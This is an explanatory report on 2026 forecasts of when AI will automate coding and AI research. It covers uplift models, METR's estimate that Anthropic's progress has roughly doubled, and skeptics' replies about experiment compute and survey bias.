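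Uncertainty about the level required for an Automated Coder changes the forecast date less when the forecast uses uplift than when it uses time horizons. If uplift is 2x and its excess over 1x doubles every five months, forecasters who put the required level at 10x and at 40x will give dates less than 11 months apart. For time horizons, Kwa considered three years of human work more than enough, while Lifland's median in December was 125 years. Time horizons have to double 5.4 times to cover that gap, which takes almost two years even at four months per doubling. The project also expected uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but thought this mattered much less than it did for time horizons.

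Time horizons have the advantage that METR can measure them for each new model. For uplift, the project had only a few surveys, one badly biased experiment and people's impressions.

The project's third method related the annual revenue of the leading AI company to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it built an Automated Coder. In an April discussion, the AI Futures Project had suggested watching for the point where revenue from AI coding is about to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow and used a current rate of 5x to 7x a year. However, revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company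 devotes to customers, so it can rise even if coding ability does not improve.

The forecasters combined the three methods and gave uplift the most weight. Uplift had a weight of about 50% in Kokotajlo's forecast, according to figures that a reader of the AI Futures Project's post quoted from the model's website.

### The three-parameter model

The simple model assumes that the excess of coding uplift over 1x doubles at a fixed interval until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

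months remaining = doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log2(19 / 1) = 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 = about 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, this gives May 2028, the date that Lifland and colleagues reported. Before then, uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 17x in April 2028. The next table changes one number at a time.

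| Present uplift | Doubling time | Required uplift | Months remaining | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 2 months | 20x | 8.5 | spring 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 7 months | 20x | 30 | February 2029 |
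| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The present values of 1.04x and 4x both come from evidence that Kokotajlo considered, and they give dates more than two and a half years apart. In the AI 2027 timelines model, by contrast, raising the starting multiplier from 1x to 1.3x changed the date by about two months.

The formula is undefined for a measured slowdown, such as the 0.84x in METR's first trial, because it would require taking the logarithm of a negative number.

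Kokotajlo's curve, extended backward, implies an uplift of about 1.22x in September 2025, close to the median of 1.25x in Anthropic's first survey, and about 1.11x in April 2025, during METR's trial. The upper end of the trial's interval for the speedup was 0.98x. The curve and the trial are compatible if engineers at AI companies were gaining from AI while maintainers of old open-source projects were not. This is plausible, but neither study tested it.

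### The evidence for 2x

To estimate current coding uplift, Kokotajlo weighed the 1.04x to 1.2x from METR's second experiment against the 4x average in Anthropic's April survey. He also used Greenblatt's private estimate that AI gave a labor uplift of 1.7x across all AI research work. The AI Futures Project reasoned that the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

The coding uplift needed for a given labor uplift depends on how much AI speeds up the rest of the job. If staff spend half their time on code, a coding uplift of 2x raises labor uplift to only 1.33x by itself. To reach 1.7x, AI would also have to make the other half of the work about 1.5 times as fast. If AI didn't speed up that half at all, coding uplift would have to be about 5.7x, and the simple model would give June 2027. A coding uplift of 2x is therefore consistent with Greenblatt's estimate only if AI already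 helped substantially with planning, reading and interpreting results.

The 2x figure is a speedup, so it is a serial uplift. The December model's website gave the uplift at the time as 1.6x, which Lifland later corrected to 1.8x. Both are parallel uplifts, equivalent to serial uplifts of about 1.26x and 1.34x. The project's estimate of the excess over 1x had thus grown roughly three- or fourfold in seven and a half months, doubling every four to five months. This is close to Kokotajlo's doubling time but supports it only weakly, because all these values were largely judgments by the same small group.

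### The evidence for a five-month doubling time

The doubling time came mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, where reported uplift rose from a median of 1.25x in September 2025 to an average of about 4x in April 2026. The excess over 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3:

log2(3 / 0.25) = 3.6 doublings

7 months / 3.6 = about 2 months per doubling

The forecasters thought this was too fast to extrapolate because Mythos Preview, the subject of the April survey, had benchmark results above Anthropic's long-term trend. They calculated when a model that good would have arrived if Anthropic had stayed on the trend, and used that date instead of the real one. With this adjustment, the 3.6 doublings took about a year, or roughly 3.5 months each. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more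 slowly.

The adjustment for Mythos Preview corrects for a jump in the model's abilities, but not for changes in sample and statistic between surveys. The only two medians from groups of similar size, from November 2025 and February 2026, show no growth. However, the February group was less dominated by heavy users, which could hide real growth.

METR's survey of technical workers implies a seven-month doubling time, which would move the date to February 2029. But few respondents worked at leading AI companies, and respondents were recalling the 2025 value a year later.

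### When a bias cancels

The forecasters accepted that Anthropic's staff probably overestimated their uplift. They argued that this would not distort the doubling time much unless the bias had been growing significantly.

This is correct if staff always overstate the excess by the same factor. If they report twice the true excess, for example, the true values were 1.125x in September and 2.5x in April. The excess still grew twelvefold, so the doubling time is unchanged. The present value would still be wrong, but Kokotajlo had not taken that directly from the survey.

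A constant bias in the whole speedup does not cancel out of the growth rate. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing both survey results by 1.5 gives 0.83x and 2.67x, and the excess over 1x has no doubling time because it starts below zero. If respondents overestimated by a factor of 1.2, the true values would be 1.04x and 3.33x, and the excess would have doubled every 1.2 months, faster than in the raw answers. A small error in the first survey has a large effect on the growth rate when the speedup is close to 1x.

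If the bias grows, the surveys overstate growth. Suppose the September answers were accurate, but staff in April reported three times the true excess over 1x. True uplift would then have risen from 1.25x to 2x, with a doubling time of 3.5 months without the adjustment for Mythos Preview and about 6 months with it.

Such an increase could occur without staff becoming more careless. One reason to expect it is METR's distinction between the tasks people would do anyway and those they choose because AI is available. If staff spend half their time on code and answer accurately but with their new tasks in mind, the excess they report will be 1.25 times the excess on their old tasks when AI makes coding 1.5 times as fast, and three times that excess when AI makes coding five times as fast.

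Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time allows for some of this, whether or not he intended it to. If the excess doubles every five months, it grows about 5.7-fold over the year or so that remains after the adjustment, compared with twelvefold in the surveys. His curve therefore fits the surveys if staff exaggerated the excess about twice as much in April as in September.

Researchers can also look for growth in coding uplift by examining engineers' code instead of asking them how productive they feel. Epoch AI analyzed 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had language models estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, these estimates totaled more than 24 hours on 8% of contributors' days, up from 2% a year earlier.

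This result is evidence that uplift was growing, but the fourfold increase is in the number of days above a threshold, not in uplift itself. Epoch AI regarded the estimated hours as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would build less or build it differently. That limit might become less accurate as AI encourages people to write more code, which is another bias that changes over time.

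### How high uplift has to go

The full AI Futures Model implies a median coding uplift of 32x when AI becomes an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo lowered this to 20x because the model does not account for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than people would. The adjustment brings the simple forecast forward by less than four months.

A reader raised the more basic objection that a large uplift doesn't show a company could do without its programmers, because an AI can multiply their output by any factor and still produce nothing on its own. The reader wanted evidence of AI working independently, such as companies that ship software successfully without experienced programmers.

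The AI Futures Project replied that AI had begun to take over coding gradually and would continue until it could do all of it, so uplift was a valid indicator of how much remained. The reader accepted some correlation, but distinguished a programmer who plans a component and has AI build it from a manager who asks for a result and leaves the planning to AI.

The arithmetic of fixed tasks supports both sides. At 20x uplift, people spend only 5% of the time the same work used to take, so AI must already do nearly all of it. But the remaining 5% might consist of decisions that AI can't make, and progress on the other 95% is weak evidence of when it will learn to make them. Halstead saw a related risk that AI's reliability and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skill and come to limit uplift. The reader also suggested that the forecast could err in the other direction, because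 managers might start giving work directly to AI long before programmers' uplift reached 32x.

### How the full model uses uplift

The full model requires a curve showing how the share of coding tasks that AI can automate rises with effective compute. This curve depends on the present uplift, the spread of difficulty among coding tasks, and the level of effective compute at which AI can do them all. In December, the forecasters had set that compute level from time horizons. In the uplift version, they instead enter the current doubling time of uplift's excess over 1x. The model then calculates the level for an Automated Coder from the curves that pass through the present uplift at that rate. Kwa had argued in February for using this kind of information about the steepness of the curve.

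In the full model, unlike the simple one, the doubling time shortens as the Automated Coder approaches. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling slightly above 100%, because the forecasters think AI will eventually do every coding task. When few tasks are left, automating a small additional share doubles the excess.

The December model's simplified uplift formula and 105% ceiling give a rough estimate of the effect. If a serial uplift of 2x corresponds to a parallel uplift of 4x, AI can automate 60% of coding tasks. For the excess to double the first time, that share must rise from 60% to 77%, while the fourth doubling requires a rise only from 95% to 98%. If effective compute keeps growing at its usual rate and the first doubling takes 5 months, the next four take about 4.7, 3.9, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Uplift then reaches 32x after about 18 months, compared with 25 months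 at a constant doubling time.

The full model also lets AI speed up the growth of effective compute and includes trends in staff and computing power. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the figures quoted from the website for the uplift method gave a median of October 2027, seven months before the simple model's date, and an 80% range of November 2026 to May 2031. Part of the difference may come from combining thousands of uncertain parameter values instead of using only the medians.

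At the same time, the AI Futures Project also corrected how it accounted for the present speedup in calibration. The forecasters had calibrated the model as if AI were not yet speeding up progress. The model therefore underestimated how fast effective compute was growing and how much growth each observed gain in time horizons had required. When the simulation then included AI's help, effective compute grew faster than it had in the calibration, so the model predicted the Automated Coder too early. The forecasters called the approximation "increasingly false" because AI had begun to speed up research noticeably.

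### The resulting forecasts

The forecasters then adjusted the model's results for factors it left out. Their dates assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

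In April, Kokotajlo's median had been mid-2028 and Lifland's mid-2030. Halstead had not published a forecast before. With a present uplift of 2x and a requirement of 20x, the simple model produces the three medians if the doubling time is about 3.5 months for Kokotajlo, 7 for Halstead and 10 for Lifland. These figures show how much the forecasters' views differed, although they are not the parameters the forecasters chose.

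Lifland made his forecast later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Halstead found the model too confident and lowered its probability from 70% to 60% for an Automated Coder by January 2030.

The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the parameters before seeing the results, but he chose all the inputs himself, so the agreement is less informative than agreement between three independent measurements would be. The project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

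### Regrading AI 2027

Kokotajlo also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario. The August review put the pace of real progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's, depending on the measures and averaging method chosen, up from about 65% in February. Some of the increase may reflect changes in method, since the project had dropped several old predictions and begun to estimate the speedups from public and internal AI systems separately.

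If progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from its publication to the start of 2027 would become 28, and coding would be fully automated in mid-2027. At 60% of the pace, this would happen in early 2028. The comparison led Kokotajlo to move his forecast earlier by only one month.

The speedup of AI research was much further behind the scenario than most other measures. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had attributed this mainly to having lowered their estimate of its starting level. They now believed that the speedup had taken until the end of 2025 to reach the level they had originally assumed for the start of that year. In the scenario's figures, that would be a multiplier of about 1.13x in December 2025 instead of 1.30x.

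The AI Futures Project explained why in a reply beneath that review. METR had not yet released its slowdown trial when the project published AI 2027, so the forecasters set the early-2025 speedup too high. The trial therefore changed one of their estimates, although it measured something much narrower than a research multiplier.

Lowering the starting value makes growth in uplift look slow in the grading, but not in a model that counts doublings. Suppose the true multiplier was 1.05x in April 2025, an invented figure, and 1.13x in December. The gain of 0.08 is less than half the 0.17 that the scenario predicted, but the excess over 1x grew 2.6-fold, compared with 2.3-fold in the scenario. The same revision can therefore lower the grade for past progress while leaving the forecast growth rate unchanged or raising it. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that pace was a less natural measure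 for uplift than for its other predictions.

The scenario's next multiplier was 1.9x, at the end of 2026. With experiment compute fixed and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, that requires a labor uplift of about 3.2x. Greenblatt's private estimate of labor uplift, 1.7x, gives a multiplier of only 1.34x.

### A growth model that starts from productivity studies

A month after the update, a group of economists used productivity studies much more directly, but their purpose was to model the effects of AI on the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published their paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which presents three scenarios without assigning probabilities to them.

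Their model requires an estimate of how much AI raises productivity on each task where people use it. They set the mid-2026 gain at 0.30 to 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or 1.35x to 1.57x, depending on the scenario. They cited a study of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Anthropic's December 2025 research on how AI was changing its own staff's work, and the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues. An estimate from people's conversations with Claude was far higher, at about 5x, but they did not use it as their starting value.

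To find the effect on the whole economy, they multiplied the gain by how much work it applies to:

rise in productivity ≈ labor's share of income × share of tasks affected × share of those tasks done with AI × gain per task

In the middle scenario for 2030, the rise is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. With the mid-2026 values of 14% of tasks affected and AI in use on 10% of those, the current rise is only about 0.3%. A coding assistant can therefore help a great deal on individual tasks without visibly raising national output.

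| Scenario for 2030 | Gain per task | GDP compared with no AI | Annual growth in the stock of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | | 1.67% |
| Modest | 1.35x | 1.6% higher | 1.69% |
| Substantial | 1.57x | 8.3% higher | 1.76% |
| Extreme | 2.2x | 32.4% higher | 2.02% |

Research speeds up in this model only because the economy gets bigger. The share of GDP spent on research follows a fixed path, so if AI raises GDP by 5%, research spending also rises by 5%. Even in the extreme scenario, new ideas accumulate only about 1.2 times as fast as they would without AI. This figure covers ideas across the whole economy, so it is not an AI R&D progress multiplier.

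In *GATE*, AI also sped up research through economic growth, but that research then improved AI software, which allowed more automation. Korinek and colleagues left out this feedback. In their model, new ideas make people more productive at everything they do but do not improve AI, whose progress each scenario fixes in advance. They described any gains from AI improving itself as "hard-coded" into the productivity gain per task. They thought their estimate of the effect on innovation was probably a lower bound.

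Stronger evidence of coding uplift would therefore increase the gain per task in their model and raise its forecast of GDP. More capable AI would not arrive sooner in the model unless the user also chose a faster path for AI's abilities.

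## Direct estimates of faster progress at Anthropic, November 2026

The August forecasts estimated the pace of research from how much AI helps engineers, relying on a guess at each step of the conversion. On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate based on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It measured this rate, compared it with the earlier rate, and then judged how much of the increase AI had caused. METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

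### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the assessment from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyze data.

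The records covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try these models itself. METR did learn when each one had become available to most employees. Those dates are useful because a model can help build its successor long before the public sees it.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic estimated the acceleration at about 1.7x in an earlier system card, and that the newest internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9x. Looking only at the public models, a skeptic could have argued that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

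Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the main conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

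### The benchmark estimate

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports being unable to get a clear account of how the two indexes differ. Todd's best guess was that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks (those an AI works through on its own), while Epoch AI's index depends more on advanced mathematics. If so, AECI is more relevant to forecasting AI research, but it may also show a larger acceleration than an index of general ability would.

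METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, so it improved about as much in one year as it would have in two at the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
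| METR's overall judgment | about 2x, with 1.3x or 3x no surprise |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The interval in the second row is wider mainly because the index depends on an assumption about how difficulty is spread across its tasks. When models solve nearly all the tasks in a benchmark, as they increasingly do in Anthropic's, this assumption determines how much progress the last few percent represent. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone are compatible with almost no acceleration.

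METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, which could exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which makes any later increase look larger.

Most of the METR team still settled on about 2x, partly because of evidence they could not publish. Their conclusion applies to well-specified tasks with answers that someone can grade. The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's.

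### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

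Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for this judgment are redacted. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. The published interviews are mixed. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that implementing an idea used to take a day or two, which discouraged some experiments, and that with AI people tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the faster progress was due to AI, and Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

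METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although some researchers saw early signs that it could. AI was therefore speeding up progress mainly by helping people.

METR measured something much closer to overall progress than developer productivity is, so its approach avoids most of the conversions that productivity evidence requires. But METR could not randomly assign half of Anthropic to work without AI, and hiring, compute and AI were all changing at once, so it had to use judgment to estimate how much of the faster progress was due to AI.

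METR also compared progress with an earlier period in which AI already helped a little, whereas an AI R&D progress multiplier compares it with progress without AI. If AI had made overall progress 1.05 times as fast in the earlier period, a further AI-caused acceleration of 1.7x would now make it 1.79 times as fast as without AI.

### What the estimate implies about labor

Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two numbers into an AI-caused acceleration of 1.7x in overall progress. Taking 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale gives about the same result:

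2^0.8 = about 1.74x

Taking 80% of the excess over 1x would give 1.8x.

The labor uplift behind this has to be much larger than 1.7x, because staff are only one of the inputs to progress. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, software responsible for two thirds of progress and experiment compute on its usual trend, the earlier calculation runs in reverse:

AI R&D progress multiplier = (1.7 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 2.05x

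labor uplift = 2.05^(1/0.55) = about 3.7x

By comparison, a labor uplift of 1.7x, Greenblatt's private estimate in the August forecast, would make overall progress only about 1.23 times as fast.

The reverse calculation magnifies any uncertainty, because each step that narrowed the range of estimates now widens it. The next table assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in every case and uses the project's rounded 1.7x in the third row.

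| Pace compared with the earlier rate | AI-caused part | AI R&D progress multiplier | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.23x | 1.35x | 1.7x |
| 1.4x | 1.31x | 1.46x | 2.0x |
| 2x | 1.7x | 2.05x | 3.7x |
| 3x | 2.4x | 3.1x | 7.9x |

The range of labor uplift that would not have surprised METR runs from no higher than Greenblatt had already estimated to nearly five times as high. Because this range is so wide, METR's assessment is better evidence about the pace of progress than about how much more productive the staff had become.

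Anthropic's employees reported even higher numbers in informal Slack polls, where they used emoji reactions to indicate how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The October average was about 12x, which METR treated as very loose evidence. If 12x were a serial labor uplift, overall progress would be about 2.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, well above METR's central estimate. If the answers were closer to a parallel uplift, the square-root rule would reduce them to a serial uplift of 3.5x, and overall progress would be about 1.65 times as fast. The second reading fits METR's estimate, but the polls were about speed, so employees may have been thinking of work they would never have done by hand.

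### Why the August model had not expected it

Less than three months earlier, the probability that AI would be speeding up overall progress by at least 1.7x in November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model. His inputs to Lifland and colleagues' simple August forecast help explain why. A coding uplift of 2x in mid-August, with the excess over 1x doubling every five months, grows to about 2.5x by mid-November. If staff spend half their time on code and AI makes the rest of their work 1.5 times as fast, labor uplift is about 1.9x and overall progress is about 1.28 times as fast. If AI helps only with code, the overall figure is about 1.15. Greenblatt had expected nearly the same range for 2026, 1.15x to 1.3x, according to Mowshowitz.

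Faster coding alone could not have closed the gap, because in the same calculation even instantaneous coding raises labor uplift only to 2x and overall progress to 1.31x. If METR's central estimate is right, AI must also be speeding up much of the non-coding work, or Anthropic must be getting more out of its experiments than the formula allows. The researcher's remark about trying far more ideas somewhat supports the second explanation. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed that a company would get a similar gain by reorganizing around abundant coding labor, though they expected it only with a superhuman coder.

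Lifland and colleagues considered whether the model had wrong parameter values or a flawed structure. One of their leading explanations concerned coding when AI is close to becoming an Automated Coder. In the simplified formula for coding uplift, serial coding uplift is 2x when AI can automate 60% of coding tasks and 5.6x at 90%, so a company much closer to full automation than the forecasters had assumed would already have a far higher uplift. They called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong.

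### The November 10 forecasts

In Kokotajlo's August model, the earliest forecast in the group, there was an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November 10, all the update's authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions.

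Only two of the seven calculations in the table use what employees reported about their labor uplift.

| Method | Uses reported labor uplift | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in labor uplift | yes | mid-2028 |
| Software speedup per index point, with reported uplift | yes | December 2027 |
| Software speedup per index point, with no meaningful AI help a year ago | no | July 2027 |
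| Trend in research taste | no | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in automation levels at Anthropic | no | late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | no | sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR | no | February 2027 |

Of these estimates, the trend in labor uplift is the most similar to the August forecast and gives the latest date. It extrapolates from employees' answers by assuming exponential growth. Lifland and colleagues thought this assumption might be too cautious, but that the answers might be too optimistic.

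The two calculations per index point instead extrapolate from the capabilities index. Each additional point seems to have multiplied the speedup of software research by a larger factor than the point before, and the forecasters assumed that this factor would keep growing. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the whole speedup arrived within 12 months, so the trend is steeper and the forecast date is earlier.

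The research taste method uses the recent pace of progress to calculate when AI's skill at choosing experiments and learning from them will reach the required level. It assumes no further acceleration from AI. The calculated date is July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the parameters. METR's report matters here because the pace has already increased, whatever the cause. Even if hiring explained the entire acceleration and continued to do so, this method would give an earlier date than the old trend.

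For the automation method, the project extended Anthropic's graph of the share of its research tasks at several levels of automation over time. Todd extended Anthropic's data similarly and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly approach full automation by the end of that year. Their agreement adds little evidence because both projections rely on Anthropic's account of its own automation. In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if better software keeps accelerating software progress without more chips.

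The model that had not predicted the acceleration gives the earliest date for a superhuman AI researcher, a median of February 2027. Lifland and colleagues obtained this date by leaving the model's parameter distributions unchanged and keeping only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress as much as METR had estimated. In the median run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and further automation then accelerated progress. The date moved later when the forecasters also required an AI-caused speedup of 1.2x in May, because most of the runs that reached 1.7x by November had grown faster than a rise from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November.

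This procedure is risky when so few runs match. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of simulations reached 1.7x by November, and those runs had unusual combinations of parameters. If the model was wrong in some other way, such as leaving out gains from trying more ideas, the matching runs reproduce the November speedup for the wrong reason, and their predictions of later progress may be wrong. The authors did not simply adopt this result, and their overall forecasts were later than February 2027.

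### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra reached a similar conclusion with less modeling in a post the day after METR's report. If AI doubles the overall pace of progress but training compute stays on its old trend, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widened this range to 2x to 3x because METR's estimates of the speedup and of AI's share were both uncertain. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor uplift has to be the square of the software speedup, or about 4x to 9x.

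Cotra then raised the estimate to around 10x because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. At the old pace, human staff and computing power grew quickly enough to offset this, but a faster pace requires faster growth in research effort. For example, improving software 2.5 times as fast as before would at first take a labor uplift of 6.25x. If each discovery then takes 20% more effort than it would have at the old pace, research effort has to be 3 times as high, and labor uplift has to reach 9x to keep progress at the same speed.

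A 10x labor uplift would mean that employees did ten days of work each day, in everything from reading to meetings. METR did not measure such an uplift. Cotra estimated it, noting that it was surprisingly close to the 12x in the Slack polls but calling the estimate very uncertain. It is higher than the 3.7x above mainly because Cotra assumed a full doubling by AI, squared the speedup, and allowed for discoveries getting harder to find.

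If the acceleration feeds on itself, Cotra argued, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that research now moves at twice its old pace, and that the pace doubles each time researchers complete what used to be a year's progress. The first such step takes six months, the next three months, and the next six weeks. However many steps follow, the total stays under 12 months. If the pace rises by only 20% with each step, the total approaches three years instead. METR's published data contain only one acceleration, which began partly for reasons other than AI, so they provide little evidence of how much each further step will add.

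Cotra also concluded that Anthropic had crossed its safety policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The version of the policy in force since July 2026 sets this threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the work, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had just told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. In August, the company had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa writes that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one indicator in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

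In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the 4x uplift its staff then reported. By October, staff reported only three times the April uplift, yet METR put the pace close to double. The April estimate now looks too high, although the surveys and the polls differ too much for a precise comparison.

### The skeptics' replies

Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely agreed with METR, gave the most detailed reply in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, arguing that experiment compute, which researchers use to test ideas, could explain much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its trend implied, then by Greenblatt's formula, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. Doubling the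 pace of overall progress would then take a labor uplift of about 3x instead of 5.3x.

The doubling was only an illustration, but Tadepalli thought it extremely likely that experiment compute had grown faster than its trend, because a company gains more from giving researchers compute when AI has made them more effective. This is a good reason to doubt the highest estimates of labor uplift. It is less clearly a reason to expect slower progress, since the extra compute would partly be a response to AI, and the company could keep adding more. METR had seen compute data that it could not publish, and may have considered this explanation when it settled on 80%.

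Tadepalli also tested what a large uplift would mean in practice. In an earlier analysis, Tadepalli had found that a serial labor uplift of 7x was enough to explain an AI-caused speedup of about 1.6x. (The plain formula gives 2.3x for the same uplift, so the analysis presumably allowed for discoveries getting harder to find.) Under the square-root rule, 7x is worth 49 times the staff, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI. The equivalent amount of experiment compute is

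7^(0.55/0.45) = about 10.8x

so the company should also prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute. Tadepalli doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

OpenAI had asked its researchers nearly the same question. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. The headcount answer, which leaves 60% of the team, corresponds to a serial uplift of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3x, and the compute answer gives nearly the same figure. Tadepalli calculated that this uplift would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, and expected the true effect to be only a little higher.

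OpenAI's question has the advantage of making respondents weigh AI against other things their team needs. An employee who clicks an emoji for "12x" makes no such trade-off, and Tadepalli suspected that few who did so would have called themselves 1,100% more productive. But OpenAI's survey compares new AI with GPT-5.2, not with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already gave an uplift of 1.3x, for example, the total uplift would be about 1.7x. That is still less than half of the 3.7x implied by METR's central estimate, though real differences between the two companies may explain part of the gap.

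Tadepalli also argued that a superhuman AI researcher might not lead quickly to AI that beats experts in every field, because progress elsewhere may depend on collecting data from outside AI research. METR's report contains no evidence about that step. Google DeepMind had caught up on benchmarks during 2026, although its published results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli took this as evidence that AI's help was not yet decisive in the competition between companies. It does not rule out a large uplift at Anthropic, since a competitor can also catch up with better ideas or more computing power.

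Others accepted METR's finding but thought forecasters were concluding too much from it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the default. Mowshowitz also thought many of the revisions were overdue, because people at the AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months.

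### Two models on one research task

METR's pilot of November 30 provides a rough comparison for the Slack polls. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to speed up a training script. Counting only the hours in which participants were actively working, METR found that Fable 5 gave a 1.8x speedup over Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's February survey, staff had reported a median uplift of 2x with Opus 4.6. If that was accurate and applied to this kind of task, Fable 5 would give about 3.6x. For Fable 5 to give 12x, Opus 4.6 would need to have given 6.7x.

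The 3.6x is close to the 3.7x that METR's estimate of progress implies, but this may be a coincidence. The 3.6x comes from multiplying a self-report by a result from a single engineering task, and the best model inside Anthropic in October may have been stronger than Fable 5. Making a script run faster also has a clear measure of success, so AI is better suited to it than to deciding what to research.
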